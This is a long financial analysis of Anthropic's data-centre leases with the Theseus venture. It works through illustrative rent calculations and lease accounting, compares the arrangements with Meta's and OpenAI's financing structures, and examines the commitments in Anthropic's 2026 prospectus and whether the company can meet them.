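The Theseus partners have not published a rent, so the following example is illustrative. A data centre with 1 GW of IT capacity costs $12 billion, excluding chips. Its owners borrow 80% of the cost at 7% interest and want a 12% return on the 20% they provide themselves. They lease it out for 20 years at a constant rent, after which it has no resale value.

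1. The owners' money costs them an average of 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 12% = 8% a year.
2. In the first year they need $672 million for interest and $288 million for their own return, or $960 million in total.
3. The rent must also return the original $12 billion over 20 years. The level payment that does both is cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the average cost of money and n is the number of years.
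4. With r at 8% and n at 20, the rent is $12 billion × 0.1019, or about $1.22 billion a year.

The first year's rent therefore repays $262 million of the cost. The repayment grows each year because less of the rent goes to interest and profit as the balance shrinks. The calculation assumes that debt and equity shrink at the same rate.

If Anthropic paid for the same building with its own money and needed a 15% return, the formula would give $1.92 billion a year. Renting would save about $0.7 billion a year, or $13.9 billion over the lease. Anthropic has not published the return it requires, so the 15% is an assumption.

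Real deals give a range for the other figures. Bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana yielded 6.58% at issue, according to Fortune (2025). TeraWulf pays 7.75% on its Lake Mariner debt, and young cloud companies that rely on Nvidia chips pay a median of 9.3%. A 1 GW campus that Meta is developing with the investment firm BlackRock in El Paso, Texas, will cost about $14 billion without chips, according to Meta (2026).

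| Change to the example | Landlord's yearly rent | Anthropic's yearly cost as owner, at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.22 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Debt costs 6.58% | $1.19 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Debt costs 7.75% | $1.28 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Debt costs 9.3% | $1.39 billion | $1.92 billion |
| Building sells for $6 billion after 20 years | $1.09 billion | $1.86 billion |
| Building sells for $12 billion after 20 years | $0.96 billion | $1.80 billion |
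| Building costs $14 billion | $1.43 billion | $2.24 billion |

Each extra percentage point of interest adds about $74 million a year, or 6%, to the rent. A high resale value can reduce the rent by more than that, but only if the landlord shares the expected gain with the tenant. A landlord who charged $1.22 billion a year in rent and then sold the building for $6 billion would earn 9.2% a year overall instead of 8%.

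Anthropic's actual rents seem to be well above the example's. At Rockdale's estimated rent, a 1 GW building would cost $1.8 billion to rent in the first year. If the rent rose 3% a year, it would exceed the $1.92 billion annual cost of owning by the fourth year. If Anthropic could earn 15% on spare money, it would need to set aside $13.3 billion at the start to cover all 20 years of rent. Even at that return, owning would be cheaper if the building cost $12 billion, though renting would be cheaper if it cost $14 billion.

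High building costs may explain much of the difference. Hut 8's 15-year lease at River Bend is worth $7 billion for 245 MW, an average of $1.9 million per megawatt a year, according to company filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*. Hut 8 expected to borrow no more than 85% of the building cost and raised $3.25 billion. If it kept to that limit, the site costs at least $3.8 billion, or $15.6 million per megawatt. At that price, with financing at 8% and a 15-year lease, the formula gives a yearly rent of $1.8 million per megawatt, close to the actual $1.9 million.

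The example leaves out tax, running costs and interest during construction. At River Bend the tenant pays most running costs on top of the rent.

### A lease is a form of borrowing

The comparison between 8% and 15% favours renting largely because it assumes that the landlord borrows most of the money and Anthropic borrows none. If Anthropic owned the building, borrowed the same $9.6 billion at 7% and needed a 15% return only on the remaining $2.4 billion, its average cost of money would fall to 8.6% and its yearly cost to $1.28 billion. Renting would then save only about $55 million a year, so more than nine-tenths of the apparent saving comes from this difference in borrowing.

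Lenders would be relying on Anthropic's future income either way. Anthropic has to pay rent before its shareholders receive anything, just as it would have to pay interest. Other lenders will count the rent when they decide how much more the company can borrow and at what interest rate. The $1.22 billion does not include these costs of the lease.

A 15% return may also be too much to require from a data centre. Investors usually set the return they require by the asset's risk, and this risk is lower because another company could rent the building if Anthropic failed. Requiring 15% makes more sense when a company cannot raise all the money it wants. Money spent on a building then reduces what it can spend on research, so the building's return should be compared with what that research would have earned.

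Anthropic might not have been able to borrow at 7% without a guarantor. The companies that support its rent could have guaranteed loans instead, but they would have wanted something in return. In November, Anthropic's stock market listing raised about $81 billion, enough to pay the owner's share of several buildings, so a shortage of cash is now a weaker reason to rent than it was in August.

The lease costs Anthropic most if it turns out not to need the space. If half the building stood idle from the start of the fifth year, Anthropic would still owe $1.22 billion a year, including $0.61 billion for the empty half. Over the remaining 16 years, it would pay $9.8 billion for the unused space, and its rent for each megawatt in use would double from $1.22 million to $2.44 million. It would recover $4.9 billion if it sublet the empty half at half the original rent.

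An owner that had borrowed 80% of the cost would face a similar problem, since its debt payments would continue. But it could sell the building and repay the loan, whereas a tenant can get out of its lease only if the landlord agrees or the lease allows it. In this respect a long lease is like a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

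### When a lease becomes a liability

American accounting rules put almost every lease on the tenant's balance sheet, but only from the "commencement date". Deloitte's *Recognition and Measurement*, a guide to the rules, defines this as the date when the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. The tenant then records two things:

- a liability equal to the present value of the rent it still has to pay, meaning the future payments reduced to allow for the time until they fall due
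- an asset of about the same size, which represents its right to use the building.

In the example, Anthropic would pay $24.4 billion in rent over 20 years, but at a discount rate of 8% it would record a liability of $12 billion. Tenants often cannot work out the landlord's rate, so they use their own borrowing rate instead. A tenant with weaker credit borrows at a higher rate and can therefore report a smaller liability for an identical building. At 10%, the liability in the example would be $10.4 billion.

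A tenant records a lease liability when it gets access to the property, even if rent starts later. In an example from Deloitte, a shop's tenant starts paying rent at the end of June but can begin fitting out the shop in March, so the lease commences in March. If a landlord let Anthropic install chips several months before rent began, the liability would probably appear when installation started. If a campus opened in stages, the company could also add it to its balance sheet in stages.

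Before that date, the tenant has to describe any significant signed lease in the notes to its accounts, but it records no liability because the landlord has not yet delivered anything to pay for. Accountants call such a lease "not yet commenced". David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, told Fortune that technology companies had not "avoided a liability through structuring" and that these leases would reach their balance sheets later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). If Anthropic signed a lease with Theseus in 2027 for a building that opened in 2029, the commitment would appear only in the notes for two years.

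A tenant may still have to record a loss before the building opens if it comes to expect that a future lease will cost more than it is worth. A tenant that controls the building during construction may also have to account for it earlier, a risk that Deloitte raises in its guide to the leasing rules. This could matter for Theseus, because Anthropic will help to find and develop the sites.

The rules divide leases into finance leases, which resemble a purchase on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary renting. Both kinds appear on the balance sheet. According to Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, a lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five criteria:

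- the tenant becomes the owner at the end
- the tenant has an option to buy and is reasonably certain to use it
- the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life
- the present value of the payments is substantially all of the asset's value
- the asset is so specialised that the landlord would have no other use for it.

The older rules set exact limits for two of these criteria, 75% of the asset's life and 90% of its value. Companies may still use those limits as a guide. In the example without a resale value, the rent is worth 100% of the building's value, so the lease would be a finance lease. If the landlord expected to sell the building for $6 billion and lowered the rent to match, the payments would be worth 89%, just under the old 90% limit. Anthropic could then have an operating lease, provided the lease met none of the other criteria.

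The type of lease affects reported profit. Nareit, the American association of property trusts, explains that under a finance lease, the tenant reports interest and a share of the asset's cost separately, and the total is highest in the early years. In the example, the expense under a finance lease would start at $1.56 billion and fall to $0.69 billion in the last year. Under an operating lease, it would be $1.22 billion every year. Anthropic would pay the same cash under either lease.

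### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta could easily have paid for its Hyperion campus itself, but it chose a structure that gave it more freedom to leave. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, according to Meta (2025). The venture plans to spend about $27 billion on buildings, power, cooling and network connections.

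Meta contributed the land and the buildings it had already begun constructing, while Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta then took about $3 billion out of the venture. It manages construction and will rent the whole campus.

Meta's first lease term is only four years, with options to extend. Bisnow, a property news service, notes that leases of this size normally last at least ten. To reassure lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. For example, if the agreed amount had fallen to $20 billion by the time Meta left and the campus was worth $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion.

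This guarantee led lenders to compete fiercely for the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). S&P rated the bonds A+, although Fortune noted that their 6.58% yield was closer to those of much riskier borrowers. Meta had other ways to borrow. Nine days after announcing the venture, it sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds and received record orders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025).

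Hyperion's first leases start in 2029 and commit Meta to about $12.3 billion, according to the filings that Hudson Labs quotes. That is about $3.1 billion a year, or 11% of the construction cost, compared with 10% in the illustrative example. Five terms at the same rent would total about $62 billion, but Meta discloses only the first term as a commitment.

Meta can leave out the optional renewals because a tenant counts a renewal only if it is "reasonably certain", which Lichtenberg puts at more than 70% likely. The tenant records the guarantee as a liability only if it will probably have to pay. If Meta thought it had a 60% chance of renewing, it would count neither, because renewal would fall short of 70% and leaving would be only 40% likely. Yet Meta would have to pay more rent if it stayed, and might owe billions under the guarantee if it left. The agreed value under the guarantee starts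 at about $28 billion, and Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee.

Meta also keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules require a company to include another entity's debt in its own accounts if the company directs the activities that most affect the entity's results and has a potentially significant share of the entity's losses or gains. Meta concluded that it did not meet this test. It reported a maximum possible loss from the venture of $45.95 billion as of the end of 2025, including future rent and funding, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*.

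Meta's auditor, EY, listed the decision as a critical audit matter, a part of the accounts that required especially difficult judgement. IFR (2026), a capital markets magazine, called the listing a "bright red flag" and argued that Meta's treatment of the debt was hard to reconcile with the risk investors thought they had taken. Deep Quarry and McKenna disagree with that reading in *Beyond the hype*. They point out that auditors use the label for complicated judgements and that EY accepted Meta's accounting.

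Anthropic appears to own no share of Theseus, which would make it easier to leave the venture's debt out of Anthropic's accounts. But a large guarantee from Anthropic or strong control over the sites could still raise the question of whether the debt belongs there.

Meta used almost the same structure again at El Paso in July 2026. BlackRock's funds own 80% of that venture, and Meta can extend its four-year lease four times, for a total of 20 years. The venture's $12.5 billion of debt equals 89% of its development costs, more than the 80% in the illustrative example. Meta's guarantee starts at about $13 billion.

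### The scale of Meta's leases

At the end of June 2026, Meta had signed leases worth $279 billion that had not yet begun, up from $183 billion three months earlier, according to BTW Media. These leases had never been on Meta's balance sheet, although The Next Web wrote that Meta had "shifted" them off it. Most will appear there as the buildings open, between 2026 and 2036.

Meta's short, renewable leases for Hyperion make up less than 5% of what it rents. In July it signed another $68 billion of data centre leases, with terms of 18 to 20 years.

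By the end of September the lease total had reached $355.7 billion, more than four times Meta's long-term debt of about $80.9 billion, according to *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. That comparison exaggerates the burden, because the lease total includes all future rent without discounting it to present value. If every lease had the same terms as the illustrative one, the $279 billion reported in June would be equivalent to about $137 billion of debt when the leases began.

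Other large technology companies have made similar commitments. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had $662 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Moody's. That was more than their combined debt as Moody's measures it. Moody's said it might adjust its debt figures for these companies to allow for the rent it expects them to pay.

### Companies that own their sites

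The companies with these leases also build and own data centres. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $78 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in one quarter of 2025, 89% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025). Most of this went on data centres and the chips and other equipment inside them.

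The largest technology companies can afford to own their data centres because their older businesses produce so much cash. In late 2025 Morgan Stanley expected them to spend about $3 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure by the end of 2028, and to pay for around half of it from cash flow. An owner avoids a landlord's margin, decides when to rebuild and keeps any rise in the value of the land and its grid connection.

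Owning data centres has begun to strain even these companies' finances. Meta expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to its second-quarter results. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier in the third quarter while its revenue grew by 26%, and that the spending left it with less spare cash. Anthropic has no older business to pay for its buildings, so it must use investors' money, loans or revenue from Claude.

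### How OpenAI gets its data centres

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, has also moved towards renting. For much of Stargate, its data centre programme, the cloud company Oracle leases buildings from outside operators and uses them to provide OpenAI with computing capacity.

Oracle therefore carries the long lease commitments, and would still owe the rent if OpenAI stopped paying. At the end of May 2026 it had $260 billion of leases that had not yet started, almost all for data centres and with terms of 15 to 19 years, though not all are for OpenAI. Such commitments and other "hidden" debts had grown more than thirtyfold in four years, according to *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*. In November 2026 Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract through share and bond sales and finance from suppliers (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured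 for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026).

In August 2026, a week after the Theseus announcement, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had leased a planned campus in Ohio about 25 times the size of Anthropic's site at Hawesville. The lease lasts 20 years. According to *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala), Nvidia will support the financing of the first 5 GW, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and be the site's only chip supplier. When the talks became public in June, *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described OpenAI as turning from building compute to renting it.

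Nvidia's part in Ohio resembles Google's at Anthropic's Fluidstack sites.

| | Hyperion | Stargate through Oracle | OpenAI in Ohio | Theseus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the buildings | Blue Owl's funds (80%) and Meta (20%) | Outside operators | SB Energy | Macquarie's funds and GIC |
| Tenant | Meta | Oracle, which supplies OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| First lease term | 4 years | 15 to 19 years for most of Oracle's future leases | 20 years | "Long-term" |
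| Who supports the finance | Meta, through its guarantee | Oracle, from its own funds and borrowing | Nvidia, for the first 5 GW | Not published |
| Chips | Meta's choice | Supplied as part of the service | Nvidia only | Not published |

Meta received the most flexible lease because investors trusted its guarantee. Anthropic could ask Theseus for a four-year lease too, but it would have to find another company to guarantee the buildings' value or persuade the owners to accept its own guarantee.

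### What Anthropic gains by renting

Anthropic has given few reasons for choosing Theseus. The announcement stresses that the sites will suit Anthropic's needs and that Macquarie has experience developing and operating data centres. The arguments that renting is cheaper, saves cash or transfers risk come from journalists and analysts, not from the announcement.

The Next Web made the argument about cash. At Epoch AI's prices, the $12 billion cost of the illustrative building would buy servers and networking for about 460 MW of capacity. An owner who borrowed 80% of that would still need $2.4 billion, enough to equip about 90 MW. Anthropic leases many of its chips, though, so it might spend the money on research instead.

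Speed could be worth more, because each server that Anthropic starts using sooner could be "wildly profitable", according to analysis reported in The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. A rough calculation supports this. A gigawatt of working capacity sells for about $16 billion a year at the cloud price estimated by 22V Research, and Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $8.5 billion a year, which leaves about $0.6 billion a month. If Anthropic had customers for all the capacity, opening one month earlier would be worth almost as much as the original example's yearly saving of $0.7 billion.

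Renting saves time only if the landlord can deliver sooner than the tenant could. Theseus's owners have experience that should help them obtain land, permits and equipment, and they could reuse contracts and lenders from one site to the next. Anthropic could also hire experienced developers to build sites it owned, but it would have to manage them while its research and sales were growing very quickly.

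A landlord can also take on some of the risk. If the illustrative building cost 10% more than planned and the rent was fixed, the owners would have to find another $1.2 billion, equal to half their original equity. They would also lose money if the building was worth less than expected at the end of the lease.

Meta did not avoid the main construction risks at Hyperion by sharing ownership. It must start paying rent even if construction is late, in return for later credits, and covers costs more than 5% over budget, according to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that relays a report by S&P. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* suggests that Meta benefits in other ways, by spreading out its capital spending while keeping control of the work.

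### What Anthropic gives up

The landlord's profit is the most direct cost of renting. In the original example, $288 million of the first year's $1.22 billion rent goes to the owners as a 12% return. If Anthropic owned the building, it would need its own return on the money it invested, so renting saves it money only if the landlord accepts a lower return. A landlord with scarce land and power can charge much more than its costs as long as AI companies are competing for the same sites.

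Moody's warned that large lease commitments would limit technology companies' flexibility if conditions in the AI industry changed quickly. The danger is greater for Anthropic than for Meta, because nearly all of Anthropic's income comes from AI. A fall in demand would reduce its sales and leave it with more space than it needed, while its lease payments stayed fixed. Other companies would probably be trying to sublet their own empty buildings at the same time.

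A company that rents also gives up any gain in the property's value. If the illustrative building were worth $12 billion after 20 years, an owner would have repaid all its debt and could sell the building and keep the full amount, while a tenant would have paid $24.4 billion in rent and own only its equipment. Anthropic could negotiate an option to buy or a share of the sale price, but the Theseus announcement mentions neither.

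The loss may be small in today's money. At an 8% discount rate, $12 billion in 20 years is worth about $2.6 billion now, and at 15% it is worth about $0.7 billion. A fast-growing company might reasonably prefer to spend its money elsewhere, especially since nobody knows how useful a data centre designed in 2026 will be in the late 2040s.

The cost of depending on the landlord is harder to estimate. Moving a gigawatt of computers would take a long time and require another site with enough power, so the landlord could demand a much higher rent when the lease ended. Renewal options at agreed rents would reduce this risk. Tenants also commonly ask the landlord's lenders to honour the lease if the lenders take over the building.

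Theseus could increase Anthropic's dependence on its landlords, because the same owners would control several of its sites. A dispute over repairs, expansion or power at one site could affect negotiations at the others. Anthropic has limited this risk by keeping its other landlords and cloud suppliers, whose prices it can also compare with Theseus's rents.

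## What Anthropic's stock market filings showed about its leases

Anthropic published its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, eleven weeks after announcing Theseus. By the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub. In the same six months it spent $482 million on property and equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, that would pay for a building of about 40 MW, without chips. Other companies own, or will own, almost all the capacity Anthropic uses.

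Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November to add its third-quarter results, and again on 10 November. In the second amendment, it reported leases and purchase contracts totalling $900.9 billion, payable up to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

### Whether Theseus is one of the landlords

Press accounts of the filings do not name Theseus, Macquarie or GIC as a landlord, though the full text may. Global Data Center Hub found that Anthropic named Fluidstack as a provider of data centre development and operations.

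Anthropic attached 33 contracts and other documents to the prospectus. Based on the list in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), they include two office leases and a chip lease but apparently no data centre lease. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic had no lease with Theseus, because American companies can usually leave out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and the list also omits the 20-year TeraWulf lease.

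The $900.9 billion includes leases that Anthropic signed after September, even those for buildings not yet built. If Anthropic had signed with Theseus by early November, the total should include that rent. Otherwise, the rent will add to it.

### Anthropic Direct

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and building for the chips that Anthropic leases, then manage the site. Anthropic is a tenant in these data centres, although the article's headline refers to its "own data centers". Theseus fits this model as a landlord that would supply the sites.

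Anthropic expects Anthropic Direct to save money in the long run and to make up a growing share of its compute. It also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it cloud services but compete with it in AI. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could put their own compute needs first and learn about its plans from its orders.

Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A 1 GW building would cost about $1.8 billion a year at Rockdale's estimated starting rent, and its servers would cost about $6.2 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. If demand fell short of expectations before Anthropic ordered the chips, it would owe about $1.8 billion a year instead of about $8 billion.

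Waiting also lets Anthropic choose the chips later, though its choice is narrower where a chip supplier has guaranteed the rent.

Anthropic has not deferred all its chip spending, though. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent, excluding interest, under five-year leases. Their short term suggests they are mainly chip leases, since Anthropic's known building leases run for 20 years.

Anthropic also expects to spend more on its own equipment. The $3.4 billion purchase of gas-fired generating equipment that Hong reported in November was about seven times Anthropic's total spending on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

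### Why the published totals differ

News reports gave totals from $417 billion to more than $900 billion within a few weeks. They counted different contracts at different dates.

| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | 30 June | Fixed or minimum purchases, including cloud service |
| $321.4 billion | 30 June | Leases that had not started |
| $417 billion | Probably contracts signed after the end of 2025 | Compute and infrastructure from several providers |
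| $530 billion | Mid-October, before the prospectus | "Data center leasing deals" |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | The $417 billion plus an estimate for later TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud service and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

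The origin of the $417 billion figure is the least clear. Hoffman and colleagues describe it as future leases, while Forlini describes it as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. That date cannot be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totalled only about $105 billion at the time. The figure probably comes from a note to the 2025 accounts that lists contracts Anthropic signed after the year ended.

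Forlini added $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031, for a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. Anthropic had left the TPU estimate out of its table of commitments because the payments were not fixed.

The Information reported the $530 billion figure before the prospectus was public. It is about $209 billion more than the total for leases that had not started by the end of June. Anthropic added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June, so the figure could be an updated lease total if most of the new contracts were leases. It could also include some cloud services.

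The June purchases, the June leases and the later $245 billion add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate of $800 billion. But Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap. For example, some of the later agreements amended earlier ones, so a simple sum may count the same payments twice.

The November totals are the best to use because Anthropic calculated them itself and included both purchases and leases. They leave out payments that depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver, which Anthropic estimated at $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Including these payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

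About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain, because either a party has the right to end the contract or conditions must be met before it begins. The supplier may still need to raise money, find a site or get official approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027.

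### How much is for buildings

No published account of the filings gives a separate total for buildings, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud service, and up to $750 billion once chip leases are included, which implies about $275 billion for chips. Subtracting $750 billion from the $895.4 billion total leaves about $145 billion for buildings, power and anything else.

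The remainder could be larger, depending on how Anthropic counted its SpaceX agreements. The $389.9 billion that Kahn counts for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft seems to include the full $120.5 billion value of those agreements. Either side can cancel them at short notice, so Anthropic may have left most of their value out of its own total, which would leave up to about $265 billion for buildings and power.

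At the rent TeraWulf will charge at Hawesville, $145 billion would pay for about 3 GW of buildings over 20 years, and $265 billion for about 5.6 GW. The timing of the payments suggests the higher figure, because half of the $900.9 billion is due after 2030, when the SpaceX agreements and the earliest five-year chip leases will have ended.

The largest cloud commitments are at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic generally owes these amounts even if it does not use the service. The Google figure is well below the $200 billion the press reported in April. Some of the difference may come from the TPU estimate that Anthropic left out of its total.

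### Twenty years of rent and fuel

Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts last 20 years, with payments that rise each year. If the increase were 3%, as it appears to be at Rockdale, the payment in the last year would be 75% higher than in the first. Some of the contracts are also take-or-pay.

Anthropic also has to pay for fuel at planned sites with their own gas plants, and that cost has no cap. A modern gas plant burns roughly 7 million British thermal units (7 MMBtu) of gas to produce a megawatt-hour, so a site that drew 1 GW all year would need about 61 million MMBtu. If the price rose from $4 to $8 per MMBtu, Anthropic would pay about $245 million more a year, or 14% of a starting rent of $1.8 billion. Anthropic could reduce this risk by buying gas in advance at a fixed price.

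The contracts move the fuel risk from the developer to Anthropic, which makes the plant easier to finance. Global Data Center Hub argues that the plant's lenders still depend more on Anthropic than chip lenders do, because chips can be taken back and sold. A gas plant is hard to move, although one with a grid connection could sell its power to someone else.

Anthropic also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's obligations under a power contract, which adds to these risks. If the landlord fails to pay, Anthropic may have to pay the supplier, on top of what it owes for its own space.

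If Anthropic replaced the chips every five years, it would have to arrange three more chip leases during a 20-year building lease, at prices nobody can know now. It would owe rent on the building even if it could not finance the next set of chips.

Anthropic's customers have made much shorter commitments. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, equal to about 15% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers in the year to September 2027. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

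### Capacity at short notice and deferred chip rent

Until the long leases begin, Anthropic relies partly on SpaceX. Between May and October 2026, its agreements with SpaceX grew from nearly $45 billion for the original deal to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. At full delivery they will cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Either side can give 90 days' notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and on the second from March. SpaceX could therefore withdraw all this capacity by the end of May 2027, but TeraWulf and Riot plan their first deliveries for the second half of that year. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic could lose the temporary capacity before its replacement is ready, especially where developers still have to raise money.

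Anthropic can also put off some chip payments. Under an agreement with Broadcom, an Anthropic subsidiary can pay its quarterly equipment fees with notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes can cover up to $42 billion of fees. They carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, or 13% if issued while Anthropic is in breach of its obligations.

A $1 billion fee deferred for five years at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion. That rate is higher than the 8.5% on the riskiest loans to AI XPV, the vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic. The notes would give Anthropic more time to pay if its income arrived later than planned, but they would make the chips much more expensive.

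### Whether Anthropic can pay

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Compute cost $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic spent $5 billion of that on short-term contracts, at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its multi-year agreements.

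The result was an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. If long-term contracts had supplied the same capacity for 40% less, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay its rent. Almost all of it came from non-cash accounting adjustments to convertible notes and similar investments, which rose in value as the company did.

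Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash. Mowshowitz's estimate of $131 billion on hand may include investments the company could sell quickly. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allowed existing shareholders to sell shares in the offering, so some of that money may have gone to them. If Anthropic received all of it, the cash and proceeds would total about $177 billion. Anthropic also planned a separate $26 billion share placement.

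That would cover two and a half years of commitments at the first year's rate, even without any income from customers. But the payments are due to rise sharply. The last column below is calculated from the 10 November amendment.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
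| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

If compute stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in sales to support payments of $117 billion. Its third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year, so they would have to triple. How soon that happened would depend on growth:

| Growth per quarter | When sales would reach $200 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 47%, as in the third quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 |
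| 20% | First quarter of 2028 |
| 10% | Third quarter of 2029 |
| 5% | Second quarter of 2032 |

If Anthropic's sales grew 5% a quarter, they would reach an annual rate of about $155 billion by the end of 2030. It could make the $117 billion payment, but compute would take 75% of its revenue, leaving much less for staff and other costs. If sales stopped growing, the payments would exceed its revenue by about $49 billion a year. The estimate includes contracts that may be cancelled but excludes any compute Anthropic has yet to order.

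### If compute remains scarce

Anthropic told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Such a mistake can be expensive, as in the third quarter, when short-term capacity made up half of its compute bill. Long leases would replace some of this with cheaper capacity.

By September 2026, the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous 12 months. Customers were free to leave, and most of the money came from those who paid according to how much they used.

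Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic's capacity could grow from 5 GW in 2026 to more than 15 GW in 2028, and estimates the gain from opening capacity a month earlier at $1.3 billion. If customers want all of that capacity, a company that waited for proof of demand would lose sales to competitors that had already secured sites.

Dario Amodei made the same argument in December 2025. He said Anthropic had to order capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring, and that it planned for growth near the 10th percentile, a level it expected to exceed about nine times in ten. But Anthropic's commitments were around $105 billion then and have since grown more than eightfold. The company has not published the forecast behind the new total.

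### If growth slows

Anthropic expects its growth rate to fall over time. Its revenue rose by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models did poorly relative to competitors', and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Lower prices could also reduce revenue without reducing the amount of compute that customers use. Anthropic would then need to sell more compute to earn the same revenue, while its rent stayed fixed or rose. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off the third quarter's revenue increase.

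*Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, considered the valuation too high given uncertainty about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position. Anthropic still sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78.

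A general fall in demand for AI might release Anthropic from some of its obligations. Lenders would become more cautious, and developers who had not yet raised money might be unable to build. Contracts that depended on that funding could then end, but Anthropic would still owe rent on the finished sites.

Anthropic warned that if demand stayed strong but borrowing became expensive, suppliers might deliver capacity late or not at all, leaving the company to buy more at short notice.

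For the owners of Theseus, the timing of Anthropic's payments matters as much as the total. Rent on a building that opened in 2028 or 2029 would start during Anthropic's most expensive years, when its cloud and chip payments were also high. If Anthropic got through those years, its existing commitments would fall sharply, and the remaining decade or more of rent would be easier to pay unless it had signed many new contracts by then.
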